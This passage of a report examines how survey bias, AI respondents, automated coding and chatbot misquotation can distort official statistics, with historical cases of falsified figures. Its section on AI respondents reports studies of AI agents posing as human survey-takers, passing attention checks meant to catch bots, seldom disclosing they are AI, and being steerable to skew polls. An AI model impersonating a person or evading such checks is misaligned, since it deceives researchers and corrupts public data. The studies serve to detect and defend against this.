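The LFS also provides a real example of drifting bias. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, September 2026) describes an experiment that linked people's survey answers to the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority. According to the ONS paper behind it, the survey contained too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. Adjusting for this would raise the employment rate at the start of 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, but would barely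 change it in 2025. A harm that lowered the employment rate by 0.1 points a year would take eight years to match the 2024 error. The adjustment affects unemployment much less. McKeown and Ayoubkhani stress that the method is still a proof of concept.

Improving the survey has distorted the trend too. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the LFS showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. The ONS thinks better data collection probably inflated the survey's figure. Anyone using the LFS that autumn to look for job losses from AI would have found strong job growth.

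By July 2026 the TLFS had not replaced the LFS, though the ONS continued to describe it as the long-term solution. Running both surveys at once has already caused one mistake. In May 2026 the ONS assigned too few staff to the LFS telephone interviews and had to carry forward earlier answers for about 4,000 extra cases. It judged the effect on the headline rates to be minimal. In one of its tests, removing a similar number of such cases lowered the unemployment rate from 4.87% to 4.76%, a difference about as large as a year of the harm in the report's opening example.

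BLS plans to add an online form to the Current Population Survey from 2027 and hopes to avoid the UK's problems. People may describe a job search differently online than to an interviewer, which would look like a change in the economy. BLS therefore proposes to run the new version alongside the old one for about 18 months, with 45,000 households a month. Two months of data would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate, and more months would allow smaller differences to be detected. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, and officials told GAO that a funding shortage might delay the online form.

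### Canada's voluntary census

In 2006 one Canadian household in five received a long census form, with questions on work, income, education, housing and origins, and the law required them to answer. In June 2010 the Conservative government announced that a voluntary National Household Survey would replace the long form in 2011. Ministers argued that the state should not threaten people with jail for refusing to say how many bedrooms they had. Statistics Canada would send the new form to about one household in three to compensate for refusals.

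Munir Sheikh, the head of Statistics Canada, resigned in July 2010 after ministers had given the impression that his agency supported replacing the compulsory long-form census with a voluntary survey. He wrote in his resignation letter that a voluntary survey could not take the place of a compulsory census.

Canada's response rate fell from 93.5% in 2006 to 68.6% in 2011. Statistics Canada had sent the old form to 200 of every 1,000 households and received about 187 replies. It sent the new form to about 333 and received about 228. It therefore collected more answers, but they were less reliable. It withheld results for about 1,100 of some 4,600 municipalities, even though it had raised the limit on non-response from 25% to 50%.

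It also acknowledged signs of bias for some groups and areas. For example, the most common birthplace of recent immigrants was the Philippines in the survey but China in immigration records. Some of that difference could come from people who had since left Canada. Most of the survey's questions had no such records to check against, so nobody could measure the bias.

A new Liberal government restored the compulsory form in November 2015, one day after taking office, and 97.8% of households that received it in 2016 replied. Response had fallen by 25 points when the legal duty to reply was removed, and it rose by 29 when the duty returned. This leaves little doubt that the duty was the cause, although other things also changed between the three censuses, including the size of the sample. Restoring the form could not recover the data lost in 2011, so researchers still can't reliably tell how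 a small town changed between 2006 and 2011.

### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why more answers may not help in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For any set of truthful answers, however people came to give them,

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The error is the average among the people who answered minus the average in the whole population. The fraction of the population that answered is f. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary. For a yes-or-no question, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population is evenly split. The correlation, ρ, is measured across the whole population, between whether people answered and what their answer is or would have been. If people who would say yes are exactly as likely to respond as everyone else, ρ and the error are both zero.

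The formula is an algebraic identity, so it requires no assumptions about how the survey worked. Nobody knows ρ without knowing the true average, but the formula shows how small ρ has to be.

Take a website that collects 250,000 answers from a country of 250 million people, half of whom would say yes. Then f is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005,

error = 0.005 × √(0.999 / 0.001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.079.

The website would report about 58% instead of 50%. The usual formula for sampling error would give it a margin of only 0.2 points.

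In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that about 11.6 of every 10,000 people who would say yes took part, compared with 8.4 of every 10,000 who would say no. Even with so small a correlation, a simple random sample of 40 people would typically come as close to the truth as these 250,000 volunteers. If the correlation stayed the same, the website would need almost 15 million answers to reduce the error to one percentage point.

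Random selection works because it leaves ρ to chance. In a population of N people, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N, which is 0.00006 here, or about an eightieth of the website's ρ. Refusals can raise ρ again, so an office that draws a perfect random sample but gets few replies may have much the same problem as the website.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found both kinds of failure in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). They compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one through Facebook and collected about 250,000 answers a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The third, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, collected about 1,000 a week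 from a panel that Ipsos had recruited by sampling addresses.

By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14, compared with the official count of doses. The small Axios–Ipsos survey was close to the count, and its stated margins of error were realistic. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 answers could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. By Meng's formula, a 17-point error implies a ρ of only about 0.01.

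The Census Bureau's failure is more worrying for official statistics. The Bureau had drawn a proper probability sample, but fewer than one in ten of the people it invited took part. The researchers behind the Facebook survey replied that they had designed it to track changes and compare places, which a constant bias would not affect much. But the bias grew as more people were vaccinated, so the survey exaggerated the trend as well as the level.

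These errors were discovered because health authorities counted the doses. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of people who have become lonelier or stopped reading the news, so a survey of either could be 17 points wrong for years without anyone knowing.

### AI respondents

Meng's formula assumes that every answer comes from a real member of the population. In online surveys that is no longer certain. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. (Some researchers also generate artificial answers on purpose, which is a separate practice.)

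Westwood evaluated the agent's answers 43,800 times, across 139 questions. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Its answers were also consistent with each other. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sports matches. Its weaknesses included naming 75% of US state capitals correctly, which is suspiciously good, and never agreeing with two of the statements in a questionnaire about wanting to cause chaos. Westwood also found that an operator could instruct the agent to push a poll in a chosen direction.

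These results show what an agent can do once it has reached a questionnaire. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that the results do not show that agents are contaminating real surveys. They say Westwood conflates three things: a person using a chatbot to help with an answer, an agent completing a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent joining a commercial panel and keeping up a false identity there. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder because the better panels check identities and devices and look for odd patterns across many surveys.

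In 2026 Westwood and Samuel Frederick published what they called empirical evidence that contamination is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues answer that the two did not publish their questionnaire or sampling method, and may have counted answers that ordinary quality checks would have removed. Westwood has also withheld the code for the earlier agent, so neither the agent nor the 2026 estimate can be fully replicated. But one of the critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the critics' reply.

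The largest attempt to measure the problem also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, led by Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon, that collected about 4,800 responses through 12 survey firms. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of these as probably not human, compared with about 16% of a separate 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Most of the flagged responses were poor, while chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people. Gordon therefore suspects that the flagged responses came from older scripted bots rather than chatbots.

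In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With so few human surveys, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.4%, so the flagged responses from the 12 firms might all have come from people. The tool might also miss an agent built to evade it, since the 125 AI surveys came from four well-known products and Prolific's own agent. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, points out that outsiders cannot test the tool.

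People who use chatbots to help with their answers are much more common than autonomous AI respondents. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of participants recruited through Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) examined how 250 people typed, copied and pasted in the summer of 2025. The researchers suspected AI help in under 10% of responses from Prolific and over 80% from Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used it. They found no autonomous agents. On Prolific, suspected use disappeared when they asked people not to use AI. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the answers got worse.

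On present evidence, Rothschild and colleagues are probably right that autonomous AI agents are rare on well-run panels, and Westwood is right that the usual checks would not stop them. Dishonest people remain a bigger problem than AI agents. Westwood cites an industry estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, for reasons not specific to AI.

### How far detection can go

When Xu and Malkin gave their survey to commercial agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer questions meant for people. These refusals protect a survey from casual users, but not from someone who tells the agent to pose as human. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine agents to pose as human. Only one regularly disclosed that it was AI, and it did so in 40% of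 its attempts.

Rilla and colleagues ran each agent through the same survey 40 times and compared the results with answers from 3,242 people. Every agent failed at least one check for bots, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' open-ended answers differed from people's much more than their ratings or timing did. The agents ran in early 2026, and some used models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, so newer agents may be harder to distinguish from people.

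The study also weakens the argument that agents will stay rare because they cost too much to be worth the small payments. People earned £0.75 for this survey. The commercial models cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, and three agents built from free software cost only the electricity for anyone with a suitable computer. Rilla and colleagues conclude that current estimates of prevalence are a poor guide to future risk. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

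In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested AI detectors on three surveys that predate chatbots, so the original answers were certainly human. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The best existing detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on answers that a model had written from the question alone. When an agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey, most scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.65. The researchers' own method, which uses patterns across all of a respondent's answers, raised the average in these harder cases from 0.61 to 0.75.

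The new method is a real improvement, but it would still miss most AI responses in a survey. With the threshold set to flag 5% of people by mistake, it catches 27.7% of the AI responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses came from AI, it would remove about 14 of them along with about 48 real people, and the AI share would fall only from 5% to just under 4%. Those 48 people might also differ from other respondents in a way that matters, and removing them would then add a new bias.

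### How a small share creates a false trend

The effect of AI answers on a result is easy to calculate:

shift = AI share × (AI average − human average).

If 5% of answers come from AI and differ from people's answers by 20 points, the result moves by 0.05 × 20, or one point. That error hardly matters in a survey of whether most people like a new product, but it would matter a great deal in a search for diffuse harm, especially if the AI share were growing.

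Suppose 30% of people report feeling lonely, but only 10% of AI respondents do. Over five years, the share among people rises to 31%, while AI respondents grow from none of the sample to 5%. The survey result is then 0.95 × 31 + 0.05 × 10, or 29.95%, which shows almost no change. If the survey company then used a perfect detector to remove the AI answers, the reported figure would rise to 31% in a single year and wrongly suggest a sudden increase. Even if the AI share stayed at 5%, a new model that reported loneliness 20 points more often than the old one would raise the result by one point.

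Comparing several surveys might not expose the error, because companies often buy answers from the same panels and the agents may share a model, as the two depression surveys did.

Open online panels are the most exposed to AI respondents, because anyone can create an account and earn money for each questionnaire. One person with a set of AI agents could submit hundreds of replies. Official labour surveys are much safer, because the statistical office chooses the addresses and nobody can volunteer. An agent also can't invent a household that an interviewer visits, and BLS's *CPS Response Rates* explains that interviewers typically visit a household in its first month in the survey, prefer to visit again in its fifth, and mostly telephone in the others.

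Online forms add a different risk to these surveys, because a real person might ask an AI assistant to fill one in. Statistical offices already let some people answer for others. In early 2026, someone else in the household answered for 36.6% of the adults in the LFS, and for 95.3% of those aged 16 and 17. A father may not know that his son has stopped looking for work. An AI assistant that could read the son's email might answer more accurately than the father, but one that could not might enter whatever is usual for a man of his age. Such answers would reflect how people lived when the model's training data were written, and would hide the changes the survey is meant to detect.

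Sending an interviewer to the door avoids most of this, but it is the most expensive part of the Current Population Survey. BLS gives the rising cost as one of its reasons for moving online.

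## AI in the processing and the reporting of figures

AI systems now do some of the work of turning households' survey answers into statistics and reporting those statistics to the public. Anyone can check a chatbot's misquoted unemployment rate against the published one. But if software misclassifies the survey answers used to calculate that rate, the published rate itself is wrong, and readers have no correct version to compare it with.

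### Automatic coding

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) collects about 300,000 reports a year, each with a short description of what happened to a worker. BLS codes each report for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body affected, the event that caused the injury, and the object or substance involved. Staff once assigned all of these codes by hand, according to the BLS paper *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*. In 2014 the bureau began to use software trained on their past decisions. *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (BLS, 2025) gives the share of codes that software has assigned since then.

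| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 95% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

To compare the software with people, BLS took 1,000 reports that it had already coded and asked three people to code each one again. On average, they chose the original occupation code 66% of the time, while the software chose it 80% of the time. For the event that caused the injury, people matched the original code 47% of the time and the software 49%. Trained people evidently often disagree about such codes. For example, if a worker slips while lifting a box and hurts his back, a coder could classify the injury as a fall or as overexertion.

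Agreement with the original codes did not prove that the software was accurate, however, because it had learned from codes that BLS staff assigned and could score well by repeating their habits, including their mistakes. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reports that BLS had since begun to use neural networks, which made "significantly fewer errors" than either people or the earlier software. Staff then had more time to contact companies and review the results.

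For each code it proposes, the software estimates the probability that the code is correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the code if this probability is above a threshold, and otherwise a person decides. To choose the threshold, BLS tried many values and compared each resulting mixture of human and automatic codes with a "gold standard" set to find the mixture with the best overall quality.

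This rule should also send more reports to people when many reports stop resembling earlier ones, because the probabilities should fall. That may partly explain why the automatic share dropped in 2020, when employers began to report COVID-19 cases. BLS does not explain the drop, however, and staffing or a software change could also have caused it.

Other offices are at very different stages of adopting AI. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 41 national and international statistical bodies. About 46% were using or trying out generative AI in data processing, which includes coding, correcting records and filling gaps. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) said in reply to a 2025 information request that it used no generative AI in live statistical production. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical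 System 2026* still describes AI use in UK official statistics as limited, and mentions an ONS tool, Survey Assist, that helps to code survey answers. It adds that nobody has an overall view of how much AI the system uses. Without one, it would be hard to tell which British figures a fault in a particular model had affected.

### New harms in old categories

Coding software becomes less accurate if it isn't updated as the world changes. Gerard quotes Lynda Laughlin of the US Census Bureau, who says that the bureau's older coding system performed worse over time as language evolved and the quality of answers declined. Software trained on job titles from before 2022 might classify an "AI trainer" as a teacher or a fitness instructor. Large language models handle unfamiliar wording better, which is one reason the bureau is adopting them.

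Software can interpret an injury report correctly and still misclassify it if the right category does not exist. Suppose people who supervise teams of AI agents begin to suffer a distinctive kind of exhaustion, and 900 of the 300,000 injury reports filed in a year describe it. The software can assign only existing codes, so it puts 500 of the reports under anxiety, which already had 5,000, and spreads the other 400 across fatigue, headaches and sleep problems. Anxiety rises by 10%, the other categories rise a little, and nothing in the published tables looks new.

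Clerks would have to use the same list of codes, but they would also read the reports. A clerk who read the same odd story twenty times might tell a supervisor, and the office could then create a code for it. If software handles 90% of the reports, clerks see only about 90 of the 900, or about three each if 30 clerks share the work.

The threshold would send more of these reports to people only if the software gave them low probabilities, which it might not. A description containing "anxious" and "could not sleep" resembles thousands of earlier anxiety reports, so the software could assign the old code with high confidence. BLS also holds back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the software, but a random sample of 1,000 reports would include only about three cases of the new exhaustion, too few for most people to recognise a pattern.

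However, software makes the omission much easier to correct later. Once someone has identified the new harm, a language model could search ten years of reports for it in days, if the office has kept the original descriptions and not only the codes. The search could recover a baseline from before the harm became common, provided that workers or employers mentioned the symptoms at the time.

AI can also help write the categories. Choi and colleagues report that the Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to draft descriptions for its updated list of occupations, potentially saving more than 1,600 hours of work. Human experts reviewed the drafts, and the bureau told the public how it had used AI. The review matters because models learn from existing text, which may hardly mention very new occupations.

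An average error rate can conceal these problems. If 3% of 100,000 job codes are wrong and the 3,000 errors are spread evenly, they make little difference to the figures for any occupation. But if all 3,000 fall among 10,000 people in new computing jobs, 30% of that group is misclassified. Laughlin therefore says that agencies need to know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect the published statistics.

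### Filling gaps and simulating people

Statistical offices also use models to impute missing answers. For example, a model may predict a person's missing income from the incomes of people with similar jobs, ages and addresses.

A model that fills in missing survey answers using patterns from earlier data can hide a slow harm. Suppose unemployment among young graduates rises from 5% to 8%, and 30% of them do not state whether they have a job. If the model fills those gaps at the old rate, the published figure is 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 5%, or 7.1%, which misses almost a third of the rise. Retraining the model on this year's answers would avoid the error, as long as the graduates who did not answer were similar to those who did.

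Some researchers use a language model to generate all of a person's answers. These synthetic respondents are a research tool, unlike the AI agents that pose as people to collect survey payments. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested them with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. For each of 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Study from 2016 and 2020, they told the model the person's age, sex, race, education, income, party and political views. They then asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly that person would feel towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants. They repeated this 30 times for each participant.

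The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but they varied too little from person to person. The larger problem was in the regression coefficients, which measure how much a characteristic such as education or income changes a person's rating when the others stay the same. Of these, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of that group (32%), or roughly 15% of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. When Bisbee and colleagues repeated the same prompts in July 2023, three months after the first run, the answers had changed significantly because the company had updated the model.

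That result dates from 2023, and its error rates are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but more recent work has raised similar concerns. In a July 2026 analysis, the OECD cites a 2025 study which found that simulated respondents tend to understate the diversity within real groups and misrepresent minorities. The OECD concludes that simulation is suitable for exploring a question but not for representing the public. At the 2026 AI Day for Federal Statistics, which the National Academies helped to organise, the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić said that a simulated respondent may also give researchers the answers they want. Gerard reports that the test discussed there was whether simulated answers, however plausible, improve an estimate that researchers can check against a known benchmark.

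Better models would have the same drawback as AI assistants that fill in survey forms, because their answers would reflect the years before their training ended and miss any later change. A model that can search the web could find published surveys of loneliness and adjust its answers, but the synthetic respondents would then only be repeating a change that real surveys had already detected.

### Correcting a model with a reference sample

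An office can use AI to process records and still remove the AI's average error from the result. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It needs a model's classification of every record and a reference sample drawn from the same records:

estimate = model's average over all records + average of (human − model) in the reference sample.

For a yes-or-no question, each classification counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first term is precise because it covers so many records, but it contains the model's bias, which the second term measures. Survey statisticians used a similar calculation, the difference estimator, long before language models existed.

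Suppose an office wants to know what share of 100,000 medical notes describe depression. A model flags 12% of them. Doctors then read 1,000 notes chosen at random. They find depression that the model missed in 40 notes (4%) and no depression in 10 notes (1%) that the model flagged. In this sample, the model's figure is therefore too low by 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. Adding these to the original 12% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

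The margin of error comes mainly from the 1,000 notes. For each note, the difference between doctor and model is +1 in 4% of cases, −1 in 1% and 0 in the rest. Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491. The 100,000 notes add a much smaller error of their own if they are a sample from a larger population. The standard error is therefore

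√(0.0491 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0071,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.4 points.

Using either the model or the doctors alone would be worse. The model would give a wrong estimate of 12%, with an apparent margin of only 0.2 points. The doctors would arrive at about 15% from their 1,000 notes, but with a margin of 2.2 points. To reach 1.4 points, they would have to read about 2,500 notes, so the model saves them from reading around 1,500.

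How much the model helps depends on how often it agrees with people. If it disagreed with the doctors on 20% of the notes instead of 5%, and the average difference were still 3 points, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points, wider than without the model. In that case, analysts can give the model's classifications less weight or ignore them.

Correcting the level of a figure is easier than tracking a slow trend in it. If the office repeats the exercise with new notes each year, the smallest change it can reliably detect between two years is about 2.8 points, by the same rule as in the depression survey. A trend of 0.3 points a year would take more than nine years to produce a change that large. If doctors read 10,000 notes a year, the time needed would fall to a little over three years. The model's uncorrected figures would appear to show the change within two years, but nobody could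 tell whether the patients or the model had changed. An office can reduce that doubt by keeping the same version of the model, and by running the old and new versions side by side before it switches.

### When the correction fails

The method requires the reference sample to be a probability sample. The records that people already review under the threshold rule are a convenient but unsuitable substitute, because they are selected for the software's low confidence rather than at random.

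In the example, the model misses about 4,000 cases and wrongly flags 1,000 across all 100,000 notes. Suppose it was confident about 3,000 of the missed cases, and unsure about the other 1,000 and all of the wrong flags. Doctors who read every doubtful note would find 1,000 missed cases and 1,000 wrong flags. These cancel out, so the corrected estimate would still be 12%, and the office would have paid for a lot of checking without reducing the error in the estimate.

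The human checkers must also work without AI. If the doctors see the model's classification before they decide, and go along with half of its mistakes, they will report only 20 missed cases and 5 wrong flags in the 1,000 notes. The correction then shrinks to 1.5 points and the estimate to 13.5%. Because there are fewer disagreements, the margin also shrinks, to about 1.0 point. The office would be more confident in its answer, although the true figure of 15% now lies outside the margin. Hiding the model's output prevents this only if the doctors do not consult a chatbot of their own, which might well make the same mistakes.

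The office must also keep the reference sample away from the people who train the model. If they train it on those 1,000 notes, its output will match the doctors' judgments more often on them than on the other 99,000, and the correction will be too small.

Human coders also make mistakes. When BLS staff recoded injury reports, they matched the original occupation code only two-thirds of the time. Random disagreements of this kind mostly add noise, but a mistake that most coders make would carry over into the corrected figure. An office can ask two people to code each record separately and a third to settle their disagreements. That costs more per record, so the reference sample may have to be smaller.

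### What a chatbot leaves out

An accurate figure can still mislead people who see it without its context. The OECD points out that a chatbot may omit the period a figure covers, any revisions to it, the method behind it or the office that produced it. Each of these affects how someone looking for harm from AI should interpret the figure.

An AI's reply about how many US firms use AI could be wrong by almost half if it left out the date, because the Census Bureau's figure nearly doubled in late 2025 after the bureau changed its survey question. A reply that gave the earlier and later figures without mentioning the new question would suggest a boom in AI use. The source matters as much as the date. When Britain's Labour Force Survey and its payroll records disagreed in October 2026 about whether the number of employees was rising, someone who heard only that "official figures" showed a rise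 would have had no reason to look for the other series.

Revisions are difficult for AI systems because the old figure remains on thousands of web pages. The OECD cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed each of 217 retracted research articles 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retraction. Research papers differ from statistical tables, but the OECD thinks that withdrawn or superseded official series may circulate in the same way.

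There is also no clear empirical answer yet to how chatbots affect trust in official statistics, according to the OECD. It says plain-language answers may make the figures more useful and so more trusted, but people may trust a figure less when they can't see who produced it.

Newspapers and politicians have always left out the footnotes to official figures too, but a newspaper prints one version, which a statistical office can read and correct. A chatbot answers each user privately and may give the next user a different answer.

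### Tests on official figures

Several researchers have asked chatbots for official figures and checked the replies. In June 2025, the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) asked for the UK's economic growth in each quarter of 1973. The ONS figures were 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%. Google's Gemini gave all four correctly. Microsoft's Copilot got all four wrong at first and right on the second attempt, and Perplexity gave a different set each time. ChatGPT's figures were all within 0.1 percentage points, but it declined to answer when asked again. Part of the confusion came from the ONS, which had two pages with different figures, apparently because it had revised the first two quarters.

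The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested ChatGPT by asking for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, as given in the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes the results. ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request within one conversation, and 17% of the time when they started a new conversation for each request. When they loaded the publication itself into the conversation, ChatGPT was right only 14% of the time. That last result rests on five attempts, so it does not show that supplying the document lowers accuracy, but doing so clearly did not solve the problem. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, the IMF paper that describes the tests, call the wrong figures "dangerously 'reasonable'", since nothing about them would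 make a reader suspicious.

The lowest scores come from a US government pilot. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for specific numbers from two federal sources. The chatbots were right 2.1% of the time on PLACES, a collection of local health statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and never on USAspending, a database of government spending. They often linked to the correct website while giving a wrong number, so a user who checked only that the link was genuine would have missed the error.

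In the same pilot, the models' difficulty lay in finding the data, partly because many federal websites load their tables in a way that automated tools handle badly. When the researchers gave the models a simulated reply from the database, the models picked out the right number nearly every time. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, similarly found that models explained concepts in education and workforce data well but struggled with specific figures, such as the enrolment at a particular school.

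More recently, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on thirty tasks in which it wrote its own programs to fetch figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Necula ran each task three times and counted an answer as correct only if the data, selection, format, values and unit were all right. The table shows how the results changed with the help Necula provided.

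| Help given to the model | Exactly right | Wrong without warning, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the name of the dataset | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's categories and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The description of the dataset reduced the number of runs that selected the wrong population or measure from 39 of 90 to 4. Extra attempts mostly fixed programs that had crashed or that a safety check had rejected. Error messages did not increase the number of correct answers, because they show that a program has failed but not that it has fetched the wrong statistic. Even with the most help, at least one in five programs that ran produced a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

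Some of the remaining errors concerned units. If unemployment rises from 4% to 4.5%, it has risen by half a percentage point, or by 12.5%. A program that reports one as the other can greatly overstate or understate a harm.

Test design can also exaggerate the failures. In an earlier version of the experiment, Necula had not told the model exactly how to format rankings and units, so the marking software rejected answers with correct figures. That alone lowered the score with error messages by 23.4 points. Necula also switched off the model's extended reasoning. A stronger model with reasoning switched on would probably do better, and most of the other tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The error rates will therefore probably go out of date before the finding that a model does much better when it can get the figure directly from the office.

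### What statistical offices are doing

Statistical offices have drawn the same conclusion, and several are connecting chatbots to their databases. In the IMF's StatGPT, a language model translates the user's question into a formal query, and the official database returns the figure. Tebrake and colleagues say that users get the exact published figure every time because the model does not generate the number. But if the model mistranslates the question, the user could still get an exact figure for the wrong thing, as happened in many of Necula's tests.

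In the United States, agencies are using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An agency sets up a server that describes its data to a chatbot and passes on the chatbot's requests. Mendoza and colleagues built such servers for their two sources, and accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. People misreport figures too. The announcement of these results, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), says that accuracy improved "by 95%", but the gain was 77 percentage points.

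The Census Bureau has published a server of this kind, though it does not yet cover all of the bureau's data. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* describes a demonstration with health data in which Claude searched the web for the share of adults in a Massachusetts county who slept too little. Claude failed to find the figure and explained how to look it up. Once connected to a server, it gave the figure immediately, with its confidence interval. Luke Keller, who leads the bureau's AI work, called the standard "one of many answers" and said that much of the bureau's data had always reached the public indirectly.

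*AI Chatbot* (America's DataHub Consortium, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for a prototype that draws on stored federal statistics, but does not state how many questions its developers asked. These servers also help only people whose chatbot uses them. Mendoza and colleagues report that federal websites received 12 million visits from ChatGPT links in August 2025. The pilot suggests that many users who did not follow a link would have received a wrong number.

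Offices can also publish data in a form that any AI system can interpret correctly. US law already requires agencies to make data machine-readable. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, an interagency group of statisticians, wants the data to be "machine-understandable" as well, with detailed context attached to each item. A chatbot is less likely to separate a number from its period, unit and latest revision if they are all part of the same record.

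The OECD wants statistical offices to monitor what happens to their figures after publication. The US Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation are developing a tool to measure how accurately language models answer questions about federal data. An office could use such a tool to ask the main chatbots the same questions every month and publish the error rates, much as it publishes the sampling error of a survey.

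Such a test would also need to include questions that do not name a statistic. People usually ask whether AI is taking graduates' jobs, rather than asking for the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A chatbot connected to every official database could answer with the correct overall unemployment rate, including its date and source, and still tell the reader almost nothing about graduates.

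## How governments have falsified or suppressed figures

A chatbot that overlooks graduates usually does so by accident, and a reader who suspects the omission can look up the official figure. Governments have sometimes prevented such checks by falsifying or withholding the figures. Soviet leaders suppressed an accurate count, Chinese officials falsified the records that statisticians relied on, and Argentina's government changed how a figure was calculated. Greek governments left some spending out of the reported deficit, and a court later convicted the statistician who issued the corrected figure.

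### The Soviet census of 1937

In January 1937 more than a million census-takers counted the population of the Soviet Union as it stood on a single night. They found about 162 million people, up from 147 million in December 1926.

Stalin had publicly committed himself to a larger number. He told a party congress in 1934 that the country had 168 million people at the end of 1933, and in 1935 he said the population was growing by about 3 million a year. These statements implied about 177 million by the time of the census, 15 million more than the census-takers found. Planners had projected about 180 million for the end of 1937. Even statisticians working from birth and death registers had expected about 170 million.

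Much of the shortfall came from the famine of 1932–33, which followed the state's seizure of grain and killed between 5 and 9 million people. The government had never acknowledged the famine. Registry offices in the worst-hit districts had stopped recording many of the deaths, so the registers also overstated the population. Mikhail Kurman, one of the statisticians in charge of the census, wrote to his superiors in March 1937 that unregistered deaths and the flight of nomads from Soviet Central Asia each explained part of the gap.

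The answers about religion were also embarrassing. Stalin had added a question on belief, and after years of official campaigns against the churches, about 57% of people aged 16 and over said they were religious.

The count seems to have been good. Demographers who later re-examined it concluded that it missed well under 1% of the population. The government interfered at the publication step, by suppressing the figure. In September 1937 it annulled the census, claiming that the organisers had grossly violated the principles of statistics, and the press blamed enemies of the people for the low total. The statisticians' only resistance had been to report what the census-takers found. The authorities shot Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical office, and Olimpiy Kvitkin, who had led the work on the census. Kurman survived years in labour camps.

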